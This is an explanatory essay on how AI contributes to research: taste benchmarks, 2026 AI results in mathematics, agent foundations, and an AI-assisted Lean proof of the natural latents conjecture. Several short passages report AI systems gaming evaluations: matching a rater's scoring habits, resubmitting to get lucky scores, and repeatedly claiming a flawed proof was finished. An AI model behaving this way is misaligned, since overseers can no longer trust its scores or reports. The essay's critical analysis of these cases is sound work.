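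A low score could therefore mean that a model has bad taste or just different taste. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was easier to complete and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own judgments of importance, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers' preferences correlated only weakly with the models' judgments of importance (0.07 to 0.23) and more strongly with their judgments of novelty (0.36 to 0.51). The models may be poor judges of importance, or the researchers may give novelty too much weight, and agreement scores can't distinguish these explanations.

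The answer key sometimes reflects one researcher's minority opinion. A single researcher supplied 38 of its 92 preferences. On 16 pairs, most comparisons with other researchers' scores contradicted the key, so a model that agreed with those researchers was marked wrong.

A model can also raise its score without judging the research. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier scores, the models often looked for habits in how each researcher scored. One model wrote in its explanation that a researcher usually gave a 3 and marked down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data. That may be a good way to predict the researcher's next score, but it doesn't show whether synthetic data is a bad basis for a project.

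Agreement with experts is still useful if experts are often right, because a model that matched them perfectly would be just as accurate and much cheaper to consult. But nobody knows how often experts are right. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two AI-written proposals, chosen by hand from 40, in the selection process for the Fellows Program, and nobody noticed. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. Baig and colleagues take this partly as a sign that models can write good proposals and partly as a sign of the limits of hurried human review.

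Other tests judge models' assessments by what happened after the research appeared. *TastyBench*, for example, has models compare 38 papers on reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, and checks their ranking against each paper's average monthly citations over its first 15 months. This avoids relying on a small panel, but a paper can attract citations because its authors are well known or its subject is fashionable.

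Tests on published research also have to rule out that a model remembers the answer. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* reported signs that models had memorised some of the papers in its test. A reader objected that the models had almost certainly not memorised any of them. In several cases the evidence was that a model had named some of a paper's authors, but it could have guessed a common surname such as Li or Wang, or the team known for earlier work on the subject. The authors agreed that memorisation was not the right conclusion and that their check had been poor.

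### Learning a field's habits

A model can learn to predict expert decisions very well if it has enough examples. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict which of four prestige tiers a paper's journal belonged to. The models saw only a short pitch containing the research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results or authors' names. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

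In management research, the best model, trained on 4,479 examples, placed 59% of 120 new pitches in the correct tier. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31%. Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority vote was right 42% of the time. This human result is weaker than it may appear, because each pitch received only about three expert ratings and the 42% excludes 31 pitches on which the vote was tied.

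Much of the trained model's advantage probably came from learning, through thousands of examples, what counts as "exceptional" in management journals, rather than from becoming a much better judge of ideas. Gong and colleagues also showed models two pitches at a time and asked which was better. One model got 84% of these pairs right after training, up from 76% before, and another model got 79% without training. So untrained models could often rank two pitches correctly while failing to put them in the right tiers. Six of the eleven untrained models never used the lowest tier at all. The experts, similarly, agreed moderately about which pitches were better but hardly at all about which tier each belonged in.

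Gong and colleagues ran two further tests of what the models had learned, with mixed results. When they cut the pitches down to brief statements of the idea, a large trained model's score fell only from 55% to 49%, which suggests that it had learned something about the ideas themselves. A smaller model's score fell from 58% to 33%, so it must have relied heavily on the fuller text. In the second test, a model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 47% on the recent pitches, while the same kind of model trained on recent papers scored 58%. The model trained on older papers called too many pitches exceptional, because journals had since raised their standards.

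This is imitation of a field's habits, though those habits may contain good judgement. Gong and colleagues treat journal tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not as a measure of an idea's true quality. *Merit or networks?* (2026), which uses an evaluator trained in the same way, also says that its scores are "not a measure of latent intrinsic merit". It acknowledges that using such scores to explain where papers end up is partly circular, since the evaluator learned from where earlier papers ended up. The model beat the editors at predicting journals' decisions, but this doesn't show that it is better at finding the best research.

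Models may do better still with a finished paper. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that a finance paper that a model scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of three top journals within two years, an increase of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. Neither the authors' reputations nor the model's memory of the outcomes explained the result. The predictive information came from the model's judgements of correctness and exposition, which a reader can check against the text of a finished paper, while a proposal has no results to check.

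Alignment researchers could train a similar evaluator on their own field's past decisions. It might save them time by rejecting proposals that nearly every expert would reject. But TASTE scored only 135 proposals, compared with thousands of examples for management, and standards in alignment may change quickly as AI systems become more capable. If alignment researchers have been undervaluing an important line of work, the evaluator would also tend to undervalue it, and its high agreement with them would make the mistake harder to notice.

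## AI mathematics: strong theory without experiments

In 2026, AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including one in July, one in October and one in November. Mathematicians do most of their work without experiments, so these results would be surprising if AI helped with experiments but not with theory.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes in several numbers and returns several others, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, explains that if the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible close to any given point. Points further apart may still land in the same place, just as two points a full turn apart on a spiral ramp lie above the same spot on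 the floor. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that this can't happen if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, and that another polynomial map must then reverse the first.

Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Using the company's model Claude Fable 5, Alpöge found a map that breaks the rule. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out:

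f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different points go to (−1/4, 0, 0). One is (0, 0, −1/4), where almost every term vanishes. Another is (1, −3/2, 13/2), which gives

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

This map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send a single point back to three places. The conjecture is therefore false for three variables, and also for any larger number, since a map can leave the extra variables unchanged. The case of two variables is still open.

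Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, said somebody had checked the result in Lean before he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) separately confirmed the result in Isabelle, another proof-checking system, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

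The formulas did not show why such a map should exist. Mathew told Roytburg that anyone could check the answer, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Mathematicians supplied much of the explanation within days. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) reports that Gallagher found an infinite family of similar maps the day after the announcement, and that Speyer explained the geometry three days later. Gao then worked out further examples in higher dimensions, supplying the main idea while Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing. AI also helped explain the map. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (2026) credits Andy Jiang, who used AI, with a geometric account one day after the map appeared.

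### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. There are 2ⁿ ways to set n switches, though clever algorithms avoid trying them all. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed must still grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists then used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

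In October 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently found algorithms that beat this limit. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments) and found the core algorithm with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Lean has accepted a formal version of the proof, but the paper's listing is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

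The refutation matters to theory but has no practical use yet. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Ignoring constants, n has to reach about 10⁴³ before the exponent falls to a tenth of n. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm simply tries every setting on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

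OpenAI asked MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and release its result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable. The team rewrote it before publication and still plans to produce a proof that people can read in full. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which outside experts help turn into understanding.

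### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, limits how far the count of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it.

Alpöge contributed much more here than anyone did to Anthropic's ETH algorithm. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes steering the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and finding the right place to apply them. Claude then took the work much further. The argument needed a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge thought this line alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

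The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to the journalist Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A version in ordinary prose runs to over 250,000 pages, according to 澎湃科技's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alpöge considered that too long to publish and released a four-page note alongside the code. The community that maintains Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed within a day that the proof was correct.

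Hardly anyone can yet explain why the proof works. The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). Persiflage wrote that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but that this is no longer true. "Now the work on RH can begin," Persiflage wrote, since mathematicians can start reading the proof.

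### Feedback from arithmetic and from Lean

An experiment corrects researchers because they don't choose its result. Testing a proposed counterexample works the same way. Anyone can put the three points into Alpöge's map and check whether it sends them to the same point. Lean checks every step of a proof, and an AI system can use a rejection to find the faulty step, repair it and try again. A rejection shows that the argument needs more work, but not that the claim is false.

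These checks are in some ways more reliable than experimental ones. Anthropic's automated researchers sometimes got a better score by resubmitting the same model and relying on chance, whereas Lean rejects an invalid proof however many times it is submitted. A correct proof also doesn't need a second dataset to show that it generalises, because it already covers every case in the theorem.

Lean still can't verify that a formal statement expresses the theorem people meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community therefore used the standard statement in Mathlib, which experts in both Lean and number theory had already reviewed many times. The community put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved exactly that. It also ran the proof through several independently written checkers in case one had a bug. For the ETH result, Szeider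 compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the paper's claim and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH.

Checking a statement takes far less work than reading 17 million lines. Checking the statement was possible because mathematicians had long agreed on what a prime number is and what the Riemann hypothesis says. Alignment researchers have no comparable agreement about what an agent or a goal is.

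### Proofs, counterexamples, conjectures and definitions

Proving a stated claim and finding a counterexample both start from a question that someone has already made precise. AI is now very good at both, and it may have a particular advantage in finding counterexamples to claims that people believe. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested people had probably made little progress because they thought the conjecture was true, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model used existing tools, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, said it "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

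The quality of a conjecture is harder to check, because a conjecture can be true and still not be worth stating. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the questions they asked were all boring, obviously true or obviously false. That judgement may not last, since Buzzard also said in the interview that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, and the Riemann proof followed four months later.

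The best evidence that a model can make a useful conjecture comes from physics. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues studied how gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, scatter off one another. They worked out the answers by hand for up to six particles and got very complicated expressions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of particles. Another version of the model then proved it. The model made a real contribution by coming up with the formula itself, but the physicists had chosen the quantity and worked out the early cases, so it could test a guess against known answers.

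In August a Claude model went somewhat further when Anthropic asked it to attack the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it produced a different new result and offered to write it up as a paper. It had apparently identified the side result as worth reporting, which is part of what Buzzard means by asking good questions. It also recommended that a human number theorist check the findings, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined how they related to earlier research.

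A definition is neither true nor false. Mathematicians keep one if it helps them prove things, connects ideas that had seemed separate and matches the cases they care about. Alan Turing's definition of computation, a famous success, was based on a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Alonzo Church proposed a definition that looked completely different, but the two turned out to pick out exactly the same computable functions, which was good evidence that both had captured something real.

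AI systems can write definitions when they have a theorem to aim at. In August, Claude agents spent eleven days producing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's, so they must also have written any definitions they needed beyond those in the existing library. But having a fixed theorem to prove limited the harm a bad definition could do. The proof would either get stuck or succeed anyway, and the error could not make a false version of Fermat's theorem look true.

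There is less evidence of AI systems producing definitions that are meant to stand by themselves. OpenAI's *Science* page describes one candidate, an exact definition of the Standard Model of particle physics using a grid of points. It credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to turn the idea into a detailed proof, which is different from having the idea. Mathematicians and physicists also take years to decide whether a definition is useful, so a good one that an AI system proposed in 2026 would have had little time to gain acceptance.

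### What one mathematician gained

Famous results are weak evidence of how much AI helps a mathematician in ordinary work. In *Large Language Models in Math* (August 2026), Aaron Pixton writes that he uses language models often but estimates that they speed up his research by no more than about 15%. Most of the benefit comes from writing code to compute examples, finding papers and formatting documents, which never took up much of his time. If models had made these tasks instantaneous, a 15% speedup would mean the tasks had taken about 13% of his research time, since 1/0.87 ≈ 1.15.

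The main bottleneck is Pixton's own understanding, which depends mostly on hours spent thinking or talking to other mathematicians. Pixton thinks 2026 is the first year that models have helped with understanding overall, and only a little. They are good at catching simple mistakes and finding easy counterexamples. They explain things poorly, either burying the point in details or summarising so much that the result is wrong. Pixton also finds that they have more trouble with open-ended problems, such as "come up with a good formula for X", than with proving or disproving something.

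In one case, Pixton asked a model to prove a statement by a particular approach. It returned a four-step argument. The first step contained a small, useful observation that Pixton had missed. The other three steps relied on plausible claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. Pixton spent several days trying to understand and repair them, then gave up and found a better argument. It would have been quicker to take the observation and ignore the rest.

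This is one person's estimate, and Pixton warns that other mathematicians will have different experiences. It also predates the autumn's results and the models behind them. A model that wrote its proofs in Lean might have saved Pixton those days, because the checker would have rejected the bad steps. It would have helped less with the larger problem of understanding the proofs. The experts now working through the ETH refutation already know it is correct but still need months to understand it.

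The gluon formula is an exception to Pixton's remark about open-ended problems, since the physicists' task was almost exactly "find a good formula." They could compare a guess with worked examples. Problems like "find a nice description" often have no such examples, so someone has to decide what counts as nice.

### When nobody knows which objects to study

Agent foundations is a branch of alignment theory in which researchers look for a mathematical account of what an agent is, which might help people build safe ones. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that the field falls between mathematics and science. Mathematicians can derive theorems from axioms that don't describe anything real. Researchers in agent foundations use almost entirely mathematical methods, but they want to understand something real, as scientists do when they look for theories that explain their observations.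 They also don't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones, and a theorem prover can't start on that problem because there is no theorem to give it.

Alex Altair doesn't expect experiments to fill the gap. Nobody can experiment on powerful agents, because they don't exist yet and would be dangerous if they did, and Altair thinks current AI models don't display what the theory is meant to explain. Altair thinks researchers already have enough information but don't understand it, and compares the situation to computer science, where Turing could work out what computation is without building a computer.

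One critic in the comments replied that this comparison picks a lucky case. Computation has a simple, elegant definition, but nobody has found one for many other intuitive ideas, and nobody knows whether agency has one. The critic also thought that a theory of agents should apply to humans and existing AI models, both of which researchers can study now. Without testing the theory on them, researchers could keep proving theorems about the wrong thing indefinitely. Another commenter answered that many of science's basic concepts came from thought alone, including Einstein's ideas about simultaneity. The critic responded that those ideas lasted because experiments later supported them.

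Altair's replies narrow the disagreement. Altair explains that "experiments" in the post did not mean all contact with reality, and worries constantly about whether assumptions are realistic. Altair aims for a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and intends to apply it once it makes strong claims. After more than three years of work, Altair had no such theory to test and would not have been surprised to need several more years.

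The achievements of 2026 give some reason to think AI could help even at this early stage. Long proofs require new ideas, and Claude's chain of √X theta lifts seems to have been one. Jiang's AI-assisted account explained the Jacobian map, and an explanation is closer to deconfusion than a bare answer is. An AI system that is good at proofs also makes it easier to try out definitions. Suppose a researcher has ten candidate definitions of "agent". The system could look for absurd consequences of each, such as a thermostat counting as a better agent than a person, and could prove that two of them are equivalent, as happened with Turing's and Church's definitions of computation. With this help, the researcher might do in a week what used to take a year.

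None of this guarantees that the surviving definition describes the systems people are worried about. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Even this broad prediction does not cover the difficulty Altair describes. Altair says that the field discards more work before the theorem stage than after it, so a system that excels at theorems would not help at the stage where most ideas fail, unless it also learned to judge half-formed ones.

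AI can contribute much sooner where researchers have already turned a vague idea into a precise conjecture. They did this with natural latents, which are variables proposed as a way to understand abstraction.

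## The natural latents conjecture: an AI-assisted proof in alignment theory

A person and an AI system could predict the world equally well while using quite different concepts. Alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions under which one set of concepts is guaranteed to translate into the other. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they model each mind as an agent that explains its observations using *latent variables*, or latents, which are quantities it infers rather than observes. They ask when one agent's latents must be a function of another's.

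### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose you flip a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If the first batch has 700 heads, you expect about 700 in the second, so each batch carries information about the other. But once you know the coin's bias, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second any better. Wentworth and Lorell call this property *mediation*. The bias also has the property of *redundancy*, which means you can estimate it well from either batch alone. A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is another example, because you can estimate it from any small region of the gas, and regions far enough apart have little else in common.

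These properties matter for translation. Suppose Alice explains the coin flips with a natural latent and Bob uses some other latent that mediates between the batches. Bob's latent must contain all the information the two batches share. Alice can recover her latent from either batch, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it.

The argument also works in reverse. Bob could use either batch itself as his latent, because someone who already knows one batch can't learn anything more from it about the other. If Alice wants a latent that translates into anything Bob might choose, she must be able to recover it from each batch separately, so it has to be natural. *Natural Latents* proves both directions and allows for approximation. The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations and divide them into the same batches.

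### Two definitions

X and Y are the two observables, and Λ is the latent. The *conditional entropy* H(A | B) is the average number of bits needed to state A to somebody who knows B. The *conditional mutual information* I(A; B | C) is the number of bits that learning B would save in stating A to somebody who already knows C, so it is zero when B adds no information about A.

A *stochastic natural latent* with error ε satisfies three conditions:

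I(X; Y | Λ) ≤ ε

I(Λ; X | Y) ≤ ε

I(Λ; Y | X) ≤ ε

The top line states the mediation condition. The other two state redundancy, meaning that someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other, even if they are still unsure what the latent is.

A *deterministic natural latent* leaves much less room for doubt. It has the same mediation condition, but each observable must almost completely fix the latent's value:

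H(Λ | X) ≤ ε

H(Λ | Y) ≤ ε

Attaching the result of an unrelated coin toss to any stochastic natural latent shows the difference. Neither observable carries any information about the toss, so all three stochastic errors stay the same, but H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y) each rise by one bit. If Alice's latent includes a toss like this, Bob can't recover all of her latent.

The bias of the coin has a milder form of the same problem. A thousand flips determine the first digit of the bias fairly well but give almost no information about the tenth. One remedy is to discard detail. Suppose Alice records only whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly determines that too, leaving about 0.058 bits of uncertainty by the calculation in *Natural Latents*. But mediation now fails, because a first batch with 950 heads predicts a very different second batch from one with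 520. A good deterministic latent would need enough detail for mediation but not too much for redundancy, and it isn't obvious that one always exists.

### The conjecture and why its authors wanted it

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that it does. In the form that Lorell eventually proved, there is a single number C with the following property. For any X and Y with finitely many values, and any latent Λ, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

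I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C × [I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; X | Y) + I(Λ; Y | X)]

In words, if a stochastic natural latent exists, then so does a deterministic one whose total error is at most C times as large.

The same C has to work for every case, or the claim would be trivial. Alfred Harwood, who later worked on the problem with Jeremy Gillen, pointed out that two crude deterministic latents are always available. A constant latent is perfectly redundant, and its only error is the mutual information I(X; Y). A latent that copies X mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X | Y). Both can have large errors even when a good latent exists. For example, if X and Y are each strings of 200 random bits, with the first 100 bits identical and the rest unrelated, then the shared 100 bits are a natural latent with no error, while the constant and the copy each have an error of 100 bits.

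The conjecture is easy to prove when no error is allowed. A perfect stochastic latent can exist only if the values of X and Y fall into blocks, so that X and Y always land in the same block and are independent within it. The block's label is then a perfect deterministic latent. In the approximate case, the blocks blur into one another, as they do for the coin's bias, and there may be no clear way to separate them.

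Wentworth and Lorell wanted the result because each definition has its own advantage. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that deterministic latents make the mathematics shorter. Any two deterministic latents for the same observables also approximately determine each other, which makes them good candidates for concepts that different minds would share. Stochastic latents are more general and easier to look for in data, since a researcher only has to find three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell had built an earlier paper on stochastic latents and thought it mediocre, mainly because that choice led to an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything." The conjecture would let them use the deterministic definition without losing generality.

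### A proof that lasted eight weeks

On 21 April 2025 the two researchers offered $500 for a proof, saying that a deterministic error two or three times the stochastic one would be fine. They spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves, and on 22 August they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which had a constant of 9. They expected nearly all their future work on natural latents to build on it. One reader, who had begun to fear that the mathematics would block the whole approach, took the result as evidence that deeper progress was possible.

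Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty but decided to study the proof instead, hoping to improve the constant. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they say they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of work. They spent several more days confirming it, and by mid-October 2025 the theorem was a conjecture again.

The flaw was in a lemma from an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The lemma concerns cleaning up a latent by replacing its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given only one of the observables. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition perfectly, because it depends on that observable alone. According to the lemma, the error on the other redundancy condition grows at most ninefold.

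To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell first diluted the latent by replacing it with a constant nearly all the time, which shrinks every error by the same factor. They then used an approximation that holds when two probability distributions are almost equal. But the approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to one, and dilution doesn't change ratios. If the two distributions give some outcome probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, diluting them a thousandfold gives 0.0002 and 0.0001, which differ by a tiny amount but still have a ratio of two.

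Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it to show that the error could grow without limit, so the lemma would be false even with a larger constant.

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests before they published, but attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen made the same assumption at first and spent a full day looking for the error in the code. So the work did have the kind of feedback loop that experiments provide, and the test results were correct, but for a while everyone who saw them explained them away. Gillen and Harwood caught the mistake by repeating the calculation at much higher precision and finding that the discrepancy remained.

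Wentworth and Lorell accepted the finding within days and thought there was a more than 80% chance that it was a fatal flaw for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They began to wonder whether they were measuring error in the right way. The conditions above use a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At the end of October, Lorell proved a version of the lemma for a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but wasn't sure that switching would be justified. Deciding which measure captures what a theory of shared concepts needs is closer to deconfusion than to mathematics, and a theorem about either measure can't settle it.

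### Looking for a counterexample

Gillen and Harwood still believed the conjecture and tried to prove it another way. They didn't succeed, but their numerical work gives a good idea of how large C has to be.

One of their cases is a fair random bit X and a noisy copy Y. Suppose the copy is wrong 11% of the time. A constant latent then costs about 0.5 bits, and so does a latent that copies X. No deterministic latent does better. A stochastic one can, by hedging. When X and Y agree, let the latent take their shared value 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, let it toss a coin. The mediation error is about 0.07 bits and each redundancy error is about 0.10, so the total is

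0.07 + 0.10 + 0.10 ≈ 0.275

once the rounding is undone. The best deterministic latent costs 0.5 / 0.275 ≈ 1.82 times as much.

Gillen and Harwood found no higher ratio for binary variables. For variables with three values each, the largest reliable ratios clustered around 1.79, although larger cases were harder to check because the search kept getting stuck. They called this moderately strong evidence that the conjecture held in general, but said they had no good leads for proving it. In January 2026 they suggested that an automated theorem prover might crack the problem "in the next year or two", and a proof came seven months later.

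### The Lean proof

On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture in Lean, with a constant of 1771. The proof came from about a month of trying different ways to use leading language models, mainly by having them turn arguments into Lean and complete the proofs there.

Lorell didn't provide a version of the proof in ordinary prose because it was "not suitable for even impolite human company". When a reader asked why such a simple statement had no simple proof, Lorell had no idea. There may be a missing intermediate theory that would make the proof short, or the conjecture may not be a natural one. Lorell hadn't checked the proof's internals very carefully and considered this "both a cost and selling point" of using Lean.

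Another researcher also tried to prove the theorem, spending around two weeks prompting Claude Fable in the background of other work. This produced a claimed proof of a similar result with a large constant, but the researcher didn't trust it and pushed for a formal version. After another week in which the formal version was always "only a couple more sessions" away, the researcher gave up. By then the model had found and repaired flaws in its argument dozens of times, and it was unclear how much of the argument was sound.

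Lean alone doesn't explain the different outcomes, because the two people may have used different models and certainly guided them differently, and the unsuccessful attempt also turned to Lean in the end. But Lean did change how each attempt could finish. A prose argument with a subtle gap looks much like one without, as everybody working on the problem had learned the year before, so a model's repeated reports of success give its user little evidence that the proof is correct. In Lean, an unfinished proof is visibly unfinished. The second researcher lost about three weeks of background effort to a false lead but didn't publish a false theorem.

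### From 1771 to less than 7

A constant of 1771 proves that the conjecture is true but is nearly useless in practice. Suppose a stochastic latent has an error of only 0.001 bits on each condition, for a total of 0.003. The theorem then promises a deterministic latent with a total error of at most

1771 × 0.003 ≈ 5.3 bits

For many small systems, that is worse than using the constant latent. The failed proof, with its constant of 9, would have bounded the error at no more than 0.009 bits on each condition. Lorell, however, describes the new theorem as stronger in form than the one the two researchers had been trying to prove.

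Other people soon improved on the result, again with AI. One contributor used Fable to lower the constant to 698, and further Lean proofs reduced it to 517 and then to 96. The newest constant, below 7, comes from a single Lean proof that combines several people's work. It tightens the guarantee in the example above to 0.021 bits.

Others worked on raising the lower bound for C. Showing that C is at least some number requires a pair of observables for which the best deterministic latent is that many times worse than some stochastic one. Lorell had repeatedly seen a value of about 1.838 in tests and took it to be roughly the true constant. Contributors raised the proven lower bound to about 1.938, then 1.948, then 1.96, and one of them wondered whether the true value was exactly 2. Then somebody found an example, built on a circle of 30 points, and proved by exact computer arithmetic outside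 Lean that its ratio is greater than 2. The best possible constant therefore lies between 2 and 7. The earlier numerical searches had correctly indicated that the conjecture was true but had underestimated the constant, because they covered only very small observables.

The size of the constant matters for understanding the theorem as well as for using it. One participant argued that if the true value is about 2, a proof that gets only 500 probably has little to do with why the theorem holds. The researcher who had given up on Fable promised, while expecting to regret it, to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

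### A stronger version, and a counterexample from Claude

Lorell's theorem adds the errors together, so a deterministic latent may do worse on mediation and compensate with smaller redundancy errors. One researcher disliked this and wanted a cleaner theorem, which would require the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one and limit its redundancy errors to a constant times the stochastic latent's.

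Another reader passed on a reply from Claude Opus 5, adding that the mathematics was over their own head. The reply showed that the stronger version is false. The counterexample uses the fair bit and noisy copy again. Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time, and consider a stochastic latent that reveals X 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. The errors, in bits, are as follows:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, added | Total |
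|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals X 1% of the time | 0.5257 | 0.0047 | 0.5304 |
| Constant | 0.5310 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| Copies X | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |

The 0.469 in the bottom row is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. The stochastic latent removes that uncertainty 1% of the time, so its redundancy error is about 0.0047. The constant latent has no redundancy error, but its mediation error of 0.5310 is slightly above the 0.5257 that the stronger version allows, so the deterministic latent has to vary.

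Any function that varies is expensive here. Arrange the four possible pairs of X and Y in a ring: (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0). Each pair shares either its X value or its Y value with the next. Suppose the function takes different values at (0,0) and (0,1). Somebody who knows only that X is 0 then can't be sure of the function's value, and is uncertain by 0.469 bits. X is 0 half the time, so this adds 0.2345 to the redundancy errors. The same cost applies at each of the four steps around the ring where the function changes. If it changes once, it must change again before it gets back to where it started, so the least it can cost is

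2 × 0.2345 = 0.469

That is 100 times the stochastic latent's redundancy error. If the latent reveals X only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 1,000, so no constant can work.

The theorem that Lorell proved holds in this example, since copying X gives a total error of 0.469, which is less than the stochastic latent's 0.5304. The stronger version fails only because it excludes the constant latent, which misses the mediation target by about 0.005 bits. Claude explained that a stochastic latent can randomize between two deterministic ones and so achieve errors anywhere between theirs, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other. It also proposed a replacement that avoids the problem by varying the weight of the mediation error in the total, instead of fixing that error, and asking for a constant at each weight. Lorell's theorem is the case of equal weights.

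The researcher immediately agreed that the stronger version was false, and was already considering a weaker one. This exchange is better evidence of where AI helps than another improvement in the constant would be. A person proposed a statement because it seemed cleaner, and a model showed what was wrong with it, explained why, and suggested something better to try. The reader who forwarded the answer couldn't judge the argument, but anyone comfortable with entropy can verify the example by hand in a few minutes. Nobody has yet shown that the replacement is the right thing to prove.

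### Checking that Lean proved the right theorem

As with the Riemann hypothesis, people still had to check that the formal statement meant what they intended. Here they had no standard version in a mathematical library to compare it with, because natural latents are the invention of two researchers.

One reader had written a formal version of the conjecture before Lorell's announcement, independently and without AI. With a small amount of connecting code, this reader used Lorell's files to prove that version too. The reader also ran the result through a tool designed to resist deliberate tricks better than ordinary Lean checking, and concluded that there was no need to trust any AI output. Another reader checked the top-level statement and the definitions it relies on, and found them correct.

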